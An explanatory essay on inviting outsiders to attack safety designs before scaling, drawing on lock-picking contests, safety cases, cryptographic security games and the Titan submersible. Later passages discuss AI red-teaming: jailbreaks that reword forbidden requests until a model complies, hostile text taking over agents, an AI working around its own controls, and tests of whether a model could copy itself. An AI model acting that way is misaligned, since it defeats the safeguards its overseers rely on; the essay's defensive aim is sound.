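# Inviting outsiders to break a safety design before scaling it: how adversarial review works

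## What adversarial review is and where it came from

In an adversarial review, reviewers try to show that a safety claim is false. The system's owner invites them in, agrees on terms with them and commits to taking the result seriously if they succeed. Engineers, soldiers and cryptographers have long used some form of adversarial review, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers have adopted it in the past few years. An early, well-documented case involved a padlock.

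### The Bramah challenge lock

Joseph Bramah, a London locksmith, patented a new kind of lock in the mid-1780s. His firm later hung a padlock of that design in its Piccadilly shop window, with a notice offering two hundred guineas (£210) to anyone who could make an instrument that would pick or open it. Accounts disagree about when the offer began. The Science Museum Group's catalogue record, *Bramah padlock and key*, dates the padlock to 1801, while others date the challenge to 1790, and an 1851 newspaper put the lock's age at about forty years. According to Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of Victorian lock-picking contests, only one person took up the offer in the decades before 1851, a mechanic who failed after a week of trying in 1817.

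Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 representing the American lock-maker Day & Newell. He accepted Bramah's challenge, and three arbitrators settled the rules. Hobbs had thirty days and could reach only the keyhole. The true key stayed under seal until he finished, when it had to work the lock to show that he had not damaged it. He began on 24 July and showed the arbitrators the open padlock on 23 August, after 51 hours of work over 16 days. The key still turned, and the arbitrators unanimously awarded him the money.

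The firm paid but protested that nobody had watched Hobbs at work, and that the arbitrators had left him a day in which he could have repaired any damage before they tried the key. It also objected that he had screwed apparatus to the wooden mounting, which no burglar could have done to an iron door without someone noticing. Later the firm added that the old padlock was a poor specimen, because its keyhole was three times too large and a workman had fitted parts so short that the lock had only half as many features to frustrate a picker.

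Despite these complaints, Hobbs won on the terms the firm had written. The notice in the window concerned only that padlock and an instrument to open it, and didn't mention burglars or iron doors. But the firm's customers cared about burglars, and the firm had never written a testable claim about them. The arbitrators did agree beforehand that an open lock and a working key would settle the matter. This was a break criterion, the result chosen before a review begins that will count as refuting the claim.

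### Confirming and refuting

Five years earlier, a committee of the American Institute had examined Day & Newell's own bank lock. It heard full explanations from the inventor, considered the known ways of opening locks and concluded that none would work. It declared the lock entirely secure unless someone devised a new method. That exception greatly weakens the conclusion, because a new method is what a buyer has to fear, and the committee was not trying to invent one. Hobbs, in his test, had a month to look for a new method and stood to win two hundred guineas if he succeeded.

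A test meant to confirm checks whether a system behaves as its designers expect under conditions they thought of. In a test meant to refute, someone who gains if the system fails chooses the conditions. Ferris, Mattsson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Red-Teaming as a Research Validation Method for Systems Engineering Thesis Students* that it helps to have someone else choose the conditions because designers build against the challenges they know about, and their own tests tend to cover the same ones.

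A red team is a group that plays the attacker against a system, plan or organisation with the owner's permission. Ferris and colleagues recount that the name comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy against a friendly blue team. Permission matters because a maker who hasn't agreed to a test may reject its result. Two days before he started on the Bramah padlock, Hobbs opened a lock by Bramah's rival Chubb in 25 minutes. The holder of the premises had agreed to the attempt, but Chubb had not. Chubb & Son never accepted the result, and Churchill found that the firm was still writing to the press about it in 1890.

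Independent assessment means review by people who did not build the system and whose pay, managers and methods do not depend on those who did. Hobbs was independent of Bramah in this sense, but he was hardly neutral, since he was in London to promote a competing lock. Churchill shows that the organisers of such contests counted on a rival's wish to win to make the attack serious, while umpires kept it fair. A reviewer who wants the system to fail may therefore do a better job, as long as someone else judges the result.

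Bramah's notice also looks like a precursor to the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report, except that Bramah would pay only once and for one padlock. Hobbs had what testers now call black-box access, a user's view of the system from outside. White-box access adds the design, the internal data and, for software, the code. A locksmith named Garbutt had something close to white-box access when he tried to open Day & Newell's lock in the autumn of 1851. He saw the lock in pieces and kept a smaller one of the same make to study, but still failed after thirty days.

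### The lock and everything around it

None of these contests tested whether valuables were safe. In 1855 thieves stole bullion from railway safes fitted with Chubb locks by copying the keys. Ten years later burglars robbed a jeweller in Cornhill, in the City of London, by forcing open the safe without attacking its lock. Churchill argues that the contests were partly to blame for the second robbery because they kept makers focused on locks while safe design fell behind.

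A safety architecture is the set of parts, rules and human checks meant to keep a system from causing or suffering serious harm. The jeweller's consisted of a lock, a safe, the shop walls, his own care and a police patrol. An AI model's may consist of training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on who may hold an account, and staff who watch for misuse and can switch the service off. Testing only one of these parts doesn't show a reviewer how well the whole architecture works.

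Scaling means giving a system more users, copies, sites, autonomy or capability. It changes how much harm a flaw can do. A manufacturing fault in one padlock endangers one owner, but a design fault is present in every lock of that design. Similarly, when a company serves one AI model to millions of people, a flaw in the model can affect all of them.

### The argument and the working system

A company that says its architecture is good enough needs reasons, and in several industries it must write them down as a safety case. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra say a safety case must contain documented evidence and a convincing, valid argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. They build it from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. For the jeweller, the top claim might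 be that a burglar cannot reach the stock overnight. The narrower claims supporting it would be that nobody can pick the lock, nobody can force the safe, and nobody else can get hold of the key. A failed attempt to pick the lock would be evidence for the first of these narrower claims.

An outsider can attack either the argument in a safety case or the working system. A reviewer attacks the argument by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference, and attacks the system by trying to make it fail. Bishop and colleagues similarly recommend separate trees of claims for the system's behaviour and for the quality of the safety case. They add that in software safety cases they often find only a tenuous link between the evidence and the claim.

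Examining the argument for a design and attacking the built device uncover different flaws. Nobody reading a description of Bramah's design would have discovered that a workman had assembled this particular padlock with parts that were too short. That came to light because Hobbs worked on the lock itself, which gave the firm a reason to open the case. But Hobbs could not have learned that a safe's door would give way, because the rules kept him from touching anything except the lock. Someone reading the argument could have quickly raised that doubt by asking why a jewel should be safe just because the lock can't be picked. The two jobs also call for different people, since examining an argument takes patience with inference and knowledge of how similar systems have failed, while attacking a device takes tools, access and practice in breaking things.

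### Accidents and attacks

Safety engineers mostly ask what can go wrong by accident. They estimate how often parts fail, check whether a single fault can cause a disaster, and add backups. Suppose a plant has two shut-off valves, each of which fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001). This figure is of little use to security engineers, who ask what an opponent can do. An attacker can disable both valves deliberately, and the failures are then no longer independent.

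The lock-makers encountered this difference but had no names for it. The American Institute's committee put the odds against hitting on the right combination by accident at several thousand to several million to one, and inferred that nobody would bother to try. Bramah's lock also had millions of combinations, and trying them in turn would have taken many lifetimes. The arithmetic was sound, but it applied only to someone relying on luck. Hobbs opened the lock in 51 hours because he did not try the combinations in turn.

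AI safeguards face both problems. A model may give dangerous medical advice in response to an honest user's ordinary question, and developers can estimate how often this happens by sampling ordinary use. Another user may repeatedly reword a forbidden request until the model complies, and developers can't measure how hard that is from the same kind of sample. An AI system may also work around one of its own controls while doing a task, even though no person intended harm. This case falls between the other two, because the designers did not plan for an opponent, but a control that only has to withstand chance failures may not stop the system.

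### Where the practice came from

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). For a long time, in nuclear power and elsewhere, much of the justification for a system was that it complied with accepted standards. Bishop and colleagues think this works well where practice is stable and experience is long, but less well where technology changes quickly. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a London consultancy, developed methods for explicitly setting out the argument that a system is safe.

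The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. The Ministry of Defence also wrote explicit safety arguments into its standards. Habli and colleagues report that by 2021, new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail needed a safety case before approval. They concede that there is very little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. They also take seriously the objection that people whose job is to argue for safety will tend to find support for it, which is a good reason to give the finished argument to someone whose job is to find flaws in it.

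Attacking a working system has a separate history. In the 1970s the US military used groups known as tiger teams to try to break into its own computers. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, reported on an Air Force exercise of this kind, which ran from March 1972 to June 1973. It tested Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once, before the Air Force decided whether to scale up its use by letting users cleared for Secret and users cleared for Top Secret material share one machine. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, wrote that they had found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its day. They thought their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself was far more important than any single flaw. After a series of improvements, Multics went into service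 in a relatively benign setting.

Cryptographers went furthest in opening their designs to strangers. Auguste Kerckhoffs had argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A designer who meets that standard loses little by publishing and gains every reader as a possible attacker. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wanted a new encryption standard in 1997, it invited designs from anywhere and published fifteen of them. Cryptographers around the world then attacked the candidates, often their competitors' designs, before the institute chose a Belgian one in 2000. The Victorians had already argued about such openness. *The Times* worried in 1851, as Churchill recounts, that a taste for lock-picking would spread among the wrong people. Hobbs answered that sort of worry by saying that rogues already knew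 more than he could teach them.

Outside testing of AI models became prominent with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI asked more than fifty outside experts to look for harmful behaviour and let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The Center had access only to earlier versions, not the final model, so OpenAI, like Bramah, was selling something slightly different from what outsiders had tested. Later in 2023, Britain founded a state body for testing advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute. How reviewers are chosen and what access they get still vary widely between fields.

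## Why a company would invite outsiders, and why before scaling

Companies that ask outsiders to attack their designs mostly give two reasons. Outsiders find flaws that the designers miss, and customers and officials are more willing to believe a safety claim that someone else has tried to break.

### Flaws that designers miss

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, has long said that anyone, amateur or expert, can create a cipher that he himself can't break. As he recounts in *Schneier's Law*, Charles Babbage noticed in 1864 that people with even a slight knowledge of deciphering felt sure they could construct a cipher nobody else could read. Schneier complains that such people fail to break their own cipher and treat the failure as evidence that it is unbreakable, when it may only show that they are poor at breaking ciphers. When someone vouches for a security system, he advises asking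 what that person has broken.

One of Schneier's readers replied with a story from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised a scheme he thought was brilliant. Years later he found it in a textbook, as a homework exercise in elementary code-breaking.

More ordinary testing doesn't solve the problem. Customers who beta test an early version of a product want it to work and have little reason to look for ways to make it fail. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier says that no amount of beta testing will find a security flaw. That is too strong, since a customer can find one by accident.

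Habli and colleagues concede that people whose job is to argue for safety, such as those who write safety cases, tend to find support for it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, calls this confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it first among her objections. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) goes further and says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

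In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a safety specialist disputed this diagnosis, objecting that Leveson was stretching the psychological term "confirmation bias." The specialist took her to be claiming that people wrongly accept a system as safe more often when they rely on safety cases than when they check off specific precautions. That claim may be true or false, but the specialist doubted that confirmation bias was the right name for the cause.

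The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led a review and judged that the aircraft's safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, and he criticised a "culture of paper safety". MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses that phrase for firms whose staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. The Nimrod case shows that a document can pass through an organisation with a strong interest in safety without anyone noticing that the main hazards are missing, though one example can't show how common such bad safety cases are.

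### When the safety argument is wrong

A manager might accept all this and still think a hidden flaw too unlikely to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that is a mistake when the claimed risk is very small. Experts who calculate the probability of a disaster do so on the assumption that their own argument is sound. A company needs the probability of disaster whether or not the argument is sound:

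P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Here P(harm | sound) is the figure in the safety case, and P(harm | unsound) is the chance of harm if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose a company claims a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. An outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that the company's argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The company's figure contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk (0.99 × 0.000001), and the possible flaw contributes 10 in a million (0.01 × 0.001). The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so refining the company's figure would hardly change the total.

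When a company claims a risk close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, the true risk could as easily be lower than the claim as higher. They also accept that the correction makes little difference to a risk that is already large, such as 10%.

Careful arguments can still be unsound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that leading journals attract. Retraction catches only serious flaws that other scientists notice, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. None of these figures comes from safety cases, and engineers with lives at stake may check harder. But the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear device tested in 1954, also had strong reasons to check their work, and they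 predicted an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. The actual explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient.

The paper's example closest to a safety case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists considered whether it could create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter, and an influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

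The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The case rested partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that survived, however unlikely survival was. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, less than 1 in a trillion per year. The conclusion held up, but until then the laboratory had relied on reasoning that did not fully support it.

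P(harm | unsound) is very hard to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. Still, a company can use the formula to see how different measures might reduce the risk. Reviewers who find errors in the argument, and get the company to repair them, reduce P(unsound). Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total risk in the example above from 11 to about 2 in a million. A second safeguard that doesn't depend on the main argument would reduce P(harm | unsound) instead. Ord and colleagues recommend splitting an assessment between a blue team of experts, who try to estimate the risk objectively, and a red team that tries to demonstrate a danger. The two teams then criticise each other's work in repeated rounds.

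### Making the claim believable

People know that a company would call its design safe whether or not it was, so even a company that is right has to find a way to persuade them. An open challenge helps because a careful company risks less by issuing one than a careless company does. Bramah's firm, for example, stood to lose two hundred guineas if it was wrong about its padlock. But a challenge persuades people only if they would hear about a failure, so a firm that can choose which results to publish loses much of the benefit.

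Shipping has long depended on outside assurance. Classification societies are non-governmental bodies that set standards for vessels, examine an owner's plans, witness important tests and issue a certificate if they are satisfied. OceanGate, a submersible company that declined to get a certificate, acknowledged in *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) that most major marine operators insist on classification for the vessels they charter, and that the process assures owners, insurers and regulators that a vessel meets accepted standards.

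AI companies say they invite outsiders both to catch blind spots and to build trust. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that outside assessors protect it against blind spots and "self-confirmation", and that it hopes inviting them will build trust in its own evaluations. It describes their task as confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them, which is quite different from asking them to show that a claim is false. OpenAI treats red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards, as separate work.

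Anthropic has emphasized finding flaws. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets an AI model past its safeguards on many forbidden questions. Anthropic explained in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that safety measures had to advance as fast as the models. It later raised the maximum to $25,000 and linked the bounty to a standard in its safety policy that it believed some future models might require (Anthropic, 2025).

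A company could also run a well-advertised contest for publicity, or to persuade legislators that they needn't act. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, discussed a contest with a $500,000 prize pool that OpenAI held for two models anyone could download. Weedon, a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, praised OpenAI for inviting the public. But she pointed out that it had asked only for new kinds of vulnerability, without making clear which ones it already knew about or had dealt with. She wrote that unless the company showed how the findings influenced its decisions, outsiders could not tell real safety work from "accountability theater".

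Weedon's test is more useful than guessing at motives, and OpenAI's record on it is mixed. Before releasing those models, OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its method for estimating the worst misuse someone could train the models for. It changed the method in response, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. But its contracts require assessors to submit their publications for approval. OpenAI says it checks them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several groups have published after such a check. Readers still cannot tell whether the company has held back a damaging report.

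Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act now requires a company whose general-purpose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate the model, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Under the article, the company can use its own staff. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

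The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. Anthropic said its 2024 bounty was consistent with the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House, and with a G7 code of conduct. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor but, the Associated Press reported, leaves them to police themselves. An auditor might only check that a company follows its own procedures, so promising an outside audit is a weaker commitment than promising to let outsiders attack the system.

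### Why the review should come before scaling

Suppose a flaw in an AI service seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. If the company runs a year's trial with 1,000 users, there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and the flaw goes unnoticed. With ten million users, the company should expect a hundred victims a year. A trial in which nobody is harmed is therefore poor evidence about rare harms, and ordinary use reveals them only after someone gets hurt. Reviewers who deliberately search for the flaw may find it while there are still only 1,000 users.

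A safety flaw is more serious when every copy of a model shares it. An airline that flies several types of aircraft can ground one type and keep flying the others, but a company that serves one AI model everywhere has no unaffected copy to switch to. An attacker who finds a way past one copy's safeguards can use it on all of them at once.

A system also gets harder to withdraw as it spreads. Users build their work around it, customers hold contracts, and investors have seen the forecasts. Managers who receive a bad result at that stage have much more to lose by believing it. Sometimes withdrawal is impossible. Weedon notes that when OpenAI released its two downloadable models under an open licence, it gave up the ability to revoke them or to enforce safeguards on other people's copies. A company planning that kind of release has to review its safeguards before release. Both of Anthropic's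 bounties tested safeguards that it had not yet deployed publicly.

Another reason software engineers often give for testing early is that faults cost far more to fix later. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that a fix after delivery often costs 100 times as much as one during early design, though nearer five times as much for small, non-critical systems. But Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort.

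A company would therefore be unwise to put a factor of 100 into its plans without evidence from its own field. But Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of resolving an issue, while the case for reviewing before scaling rests mostly on the harm a flaw does to users before anyone repairs it, and on what the company then pays for withdrawal and compensation. Both grow with the number of users, even if the repair takes an engineer one afternoon before or after scaling.

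### What a review is worth

A company can roughly estimate whether a review is worth paying for. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the design has a serious flaw, and a 60% chance that the review would find such a flaw if there were one (the review's detection power). A flaw costs $5m if the company deals with it before scaling and $500m if it comes to light afterwards. The review then has a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) of replacing a $500m loss with a $5m one, so the expected saving is 0.12 × $495m, or $59.4m. If the review costs $2m, the company comes out $57.4m ahead on average.

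The review breaks even when the chance of a serious flaw multiplied by the detection power equals $2m ÷ $495m, or about 0.4%. At a detection power of 60%, the company should pay for the review if it puts the chance of a serious flaw above about 0.67%, or 1 in 150. This answer changes a good deal with the inputs, so the decision is less easy than it looks here.

| Assumptions | Expected saving | Saving minus the $2m cost |
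|---|---|---|
| As above | $59.4m | $57.4m |
| Detection power is 20% | $19.8m | $17.8m |
| Chance of a serious flaw is 2% | $5.9m | $3.9m |
| Only one such flaw in ten ever causes the $500m loss | $5.4m | $3.4m |
| All three changes together | $0.2m | −$1.8m |

Each of the changed assumptions is plausible. The review is still worth buying if only one of them holds, but if they all hold, it wastes a small amount of money. To use this calculation honestly, a company should try pessimistic and optimistic values for every input and see whether the decision changes.

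The detection power should count only flaws that the company's own tests would have missed. The review also saves nothing unless the company is willing to act on the result. False alarms cost money too, and the figures above don't include that cost.

The estimate of a 20% chance is more troubling because it probably comes from the people who designed the system. If Schneier is right, designers with the worst blind spots will give the lowest estimates and conclude that they don't need a review. An outsider's estimate, or the record of similar systems, would be a better starting point. The company may also count only its own losses. If most of the harm would fall on users or bystanders, the review could be well worth its price to society but not to the company, which is one reason for governments to require it.

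### Delay, leaked secrets and a map for attackers

If each month of delay in the example costs the company $10m in sales, the expected gain from the review disappears after just under six months. This is a good reason to book reviewers early and agree on a deadline, but a weaker reason to skip the review, since the company can usually keep serving its trial users and delay only the expansion.

Outsiders may also leak secrets, and the most useful reviewers often need the most access. OpenAI requires assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements. By default, it gives them access to models meant for the public. It provides more sensitive access, such as to models that answer even harmful requests, only when a test requires it. Every additional reviewer could still lose or sell what they have seen. A company can reduce that risk by limiting what reviewers see, but they will then find fewer flaws.

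The objection that reviewers' findings help attackers is harder to dismiss for AI than it was for locks. Hobbs could say that rogues already knew more than he could teach them, and anyone who read his methods still needed his skill to use them. But anyone who can type may be able to reuse a jailbreak the day it leaks. Anthropic ran its bounties by invitation and gave participants access in a controlled environment, though it said it limited the numbers so it could respond promptly to submissions.

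Holding the review before launch also limits the damage from a leak. If a method for defeating an unreleased safeguard gets out, attackers have no public system to use it on, and the company can repair the safeguard before releasing it. The same leak a year after launch would put every user at risk. Refusing outside review leaves the flaw in place for someone who has made no agreement with the company to find.

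### OceanGate and the Titan

OceanGate raised several of these objections when it decided not to have its submersible *Titan* classified. The company took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, which lies about 3,900 metres down. *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes, while deep-diving submersibles typically have spherical hulls of steel or titanium.

Former employees said OceanGate originally planned to have *Titan* classified, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). Stockton Rush, the chief executive, decided that this would take too long, and the company abandoned the effort in 2018. That March, members of the submersible industry drafted a letter asking him at least to let a classification society review and witness a programme of prototype tests (Marine Technology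 Society, 2018). The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter, but one signatory testified that Rush had received it and had told him that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable". When another expert pressed him, Rush replied that he had had enough of people in the industry who tried to "use a safety argument to stop innovation" (Fortune, 2023).

OceanGate explained itself publicly in February 2019. It said that classification societies could take years to approve a new kind of design, and that teaching outsiders about every innovation before testing it would hold the company back. It added that operators' mistakes cause most accidents and that classification does little to prevent those mistakes. It also said its hull-monitoring sensors would detect damage well before the situation became life-threatening.

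Parts of this were reasonable. Approving an unusual design does take time, and a certificate for a hull can't guarantee that the crew will follow procedures. But passengers' lives depended on the claim about the sensors, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concluded that OceanGate had never tested the acoustic part of the system to show that it would consistently give enough warning.

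OceanGate had already seen its calculations fail. In 2015 a contractor's stress analysis indicated that a carbon-fibre cylinder would implode at a depth of about 13,200 metres, but a one-third scale model imploded at about 4,200 metres the following year. The first full-size hull cracked in 2019, and OceanGate built a second hull. In July 2022, as *Titan* neared the surface after a dive to the wreck, people on board heard a loud bang. The NTSB later concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate should have taken *Titan* out of service immediately. Instead, OceanGate misread the sensor data and kept diving. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing Rush and the four people with him.

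The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable. The investigators mainly blamed OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance. They also found that Rush could ignore vital inspections and data because in 2023 the company had no outside oversight and too few experienced staff.

OceanGate's own people had seen serious problems, so blind spots explain only part of what happened. Rush fired the director of marine operations in 2018, shortly after the director inspected the first hull and argued for more caution. In 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve the cracked hull for an expedition, and he lost his job too. Rush left that post empty for the 2023 season. He could not fire the staff of a classification society, which is a reason to use outsiders even when insiders know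 what is wrong. But outsiders can't help a company that won't listen. Boeing did an early feasibility study for OceanGate and withdrew after the company did not follow its recommendations.

OceanGate's finances made it harder to stop. It sold expeditions before it could show that it had a strong enough hull. Customers paid in advance, and OceanGate spent their fees on running the business. Cancelling the 2019 expedition cost it a $1.1m sponsorship, and by 2023 it was asking employees to go without pay for a time. The Coast Guard's investigators thought that spending the fees immediately had added to the pressure to dive.

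Patrick Lahey, whose company Triton builds certified submersibles, told Congress in *Statement of Patrick Lahey* (2023) that *Titan*'s design would have failed any kind of peer review. Lahey is a competitor, but investigators who don't sell submersibles also found the engineering inadequate.

One disaster can't show how often outside review prevents disasters. Investigators study a company that declined classification and lost a vessel, but they have no reason to study one that declined it and had no accident. OceanGate also did so much else wrong, such as leaving *Titan* uncovered outdoors through a Newfoundland winter, that nobody can isolate the effect of declining classification. A company that disregarded its engineers and Boeing might also have disregarded a classification society. The industry's letter cited broader evidence, forty years of safe operation under accepted standards.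 However, its signatories had a stake in those standards, and most of the vessels behind that record had more conventional designs than *Titan*.

Classification is also milder than adversarial review, since surveyors check a vessel against rules and do not try to break it. The Canadian investigators found that OceanGate had never confirmed that the finished carbon-fibre cylinder had the properties its designers had assumed. Even a surveyor who was not trying to break the design could have asked for that evidence before *Titan* carried passengers.

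## Stating the safety claim so that it can be shown false

OceanGate said its sensors would detect damage to *Titan*'s hull well before the situation became life-threatening. Nobody could have tested that claim without knowing how long "well before" was. If the sensors had given ten minutes' warning and *Titan* had needed an hour to surface, OceanGate could still have said the sensors worked.

"Our architecture is safe" is even harder to test, because it names no danger. If a reviewer makes the system fail, the company can answer that it never meant the system to withstand that kind of attack. A hostile critic can also take "safe" literally and call the claim false without doing any work, since every system fails under some conditions. A review can settle the matter only if both sides agree beforehand on what the company is claiming.

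### What a testable claim has to fix

The claim has to name the system, including its version. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's project overview, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), separates tests of an AI model from tests of a configured system or a set of safeguards, because their results support different conclusions. A model that refuses very little may be used with a good filter, and that filter may cover only one of the products that use the model.

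For the same reason, developers have to state in the claim who will use the system and where. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on their safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, since they may apply different safeguards to different customer groups.

The claim also has to specify the harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not pose a risk of large-scale harm above a threshold T, which the developer could express as expected deaths per year or as financial damage. Reviewers can't observe expected deaths during a two-month test, so the claim also needs something they can observe, such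 as the number of forbidden questions the assistant answers, and an argument that connects it to the harm.

The claim must specify the attacker's skill, time, access and money. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and they count only attempts on which he spends more than two weeks. Their argument requires reviewers who are, on average, more competent than this novice and at least as well resourced. If the reviewers are weaker than the attacker in the claim, their failure is weak evidence that he would fail.

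How strict these requirements should be depends on the decision the claim supports. A filter good enough for a trial with 1,000 users may not be good enough for ten million. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is meant to inform decisions about whether to deploy a model, and it anticipates other safety cases for deciding whether to start or continue training one.

A claim also needs a time limit, because attackers learn. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example must show that the risk will stay below the threshold for the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. The month is an arbitrary figure for the time the developer needs to notice and correct a problem. If a company needs three months to replace a filter, its claim should cover the next three months.

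The last part is the break criterion, which must define what a reviewer has to show, how reliably the attack has to work and who will judge it. OpenAI's public safety bounty, as described in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), covers attacks in which hostile text takes control of an AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold is sensible for deciding which reports to pay for, since staff have to reproduce them, but it would be a poor definition of safety. An attack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, yet if 10,000 agents read a web page containing the hostile text, the attacker would control about 1,000 of them.

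### Security games in cryptography

Cryptographers once had similar trouble with the word "secure". Since the early 1980s they have dealt with it by writing their claims as security games, which are imaginary contests between an attacker and a referee. The rules fix what the attacker is given, what he may ask for and what counts as winning. The designer then claims that no attacker with a stated amount of computing power can do noticeably better than chance.

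A standard game for encryption, which grew out of work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, goes like this:

1. The referee picks a secret key at random. The attacker knows everything about the encryption method except the key.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages he likes and receives the encrypted versions.
3. He then submits two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the result.
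4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then has to say which of the two messages the referee chose.

Someone who guesses blindly is right half the time, so cryptographers measure how far the attacker gets from one half:

advantage = |P(correct answer) − 1/2|

An attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01, and cryptographers would consider the cipher broken. A designer might claim that no attacker who performs 2⁸⁰ operations and asks for 2⁴⁰ encryptions has an advantage above 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Theoretical papers usually avoid particular numbers and instead require that the advantage shrink faster than one over any power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

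Letting the attacker choose both messages is reasonable because real attackers often know that a message is either "yes" or "no" and need only find out which. The game also exposes a flaw that a designer could easily miss. Suppose a cipher always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker can ask for the encryption of "yes" in step 2, submit "yes" and "no" in step 3, and compare the results to be right every time, however long the key is.

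The rules also limit what the designer is claiming. The two messages must have equal length because encryption does not usually hide length. The attacker can't steal the key or ask the referee to decrypt anything. That last restriction turned out to matter in 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that the error messages of some web servers revealed whether an encrypted message had the right form, and that about a million such replies could be enough to decrypt a recorded message. Cryptographers already had a stricter game in which the attacker may ask for decryptions. A scheme that met the stricter standard, properly implemented, would have resisted this attack.

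Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody has yet solved. Nobody has such a proof for an AI filter, but AI testers can still set up the same kind of game, which requires them to write down what the attacker can do before the attack starts.

### How Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak

When Anthropic announced its 2024 bounty, it defined a universal jailbreak as one that got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions", and left the details to the instructions for participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) later defined it more fully as a way of prompting a model that reliably gets past its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific and harmful information.

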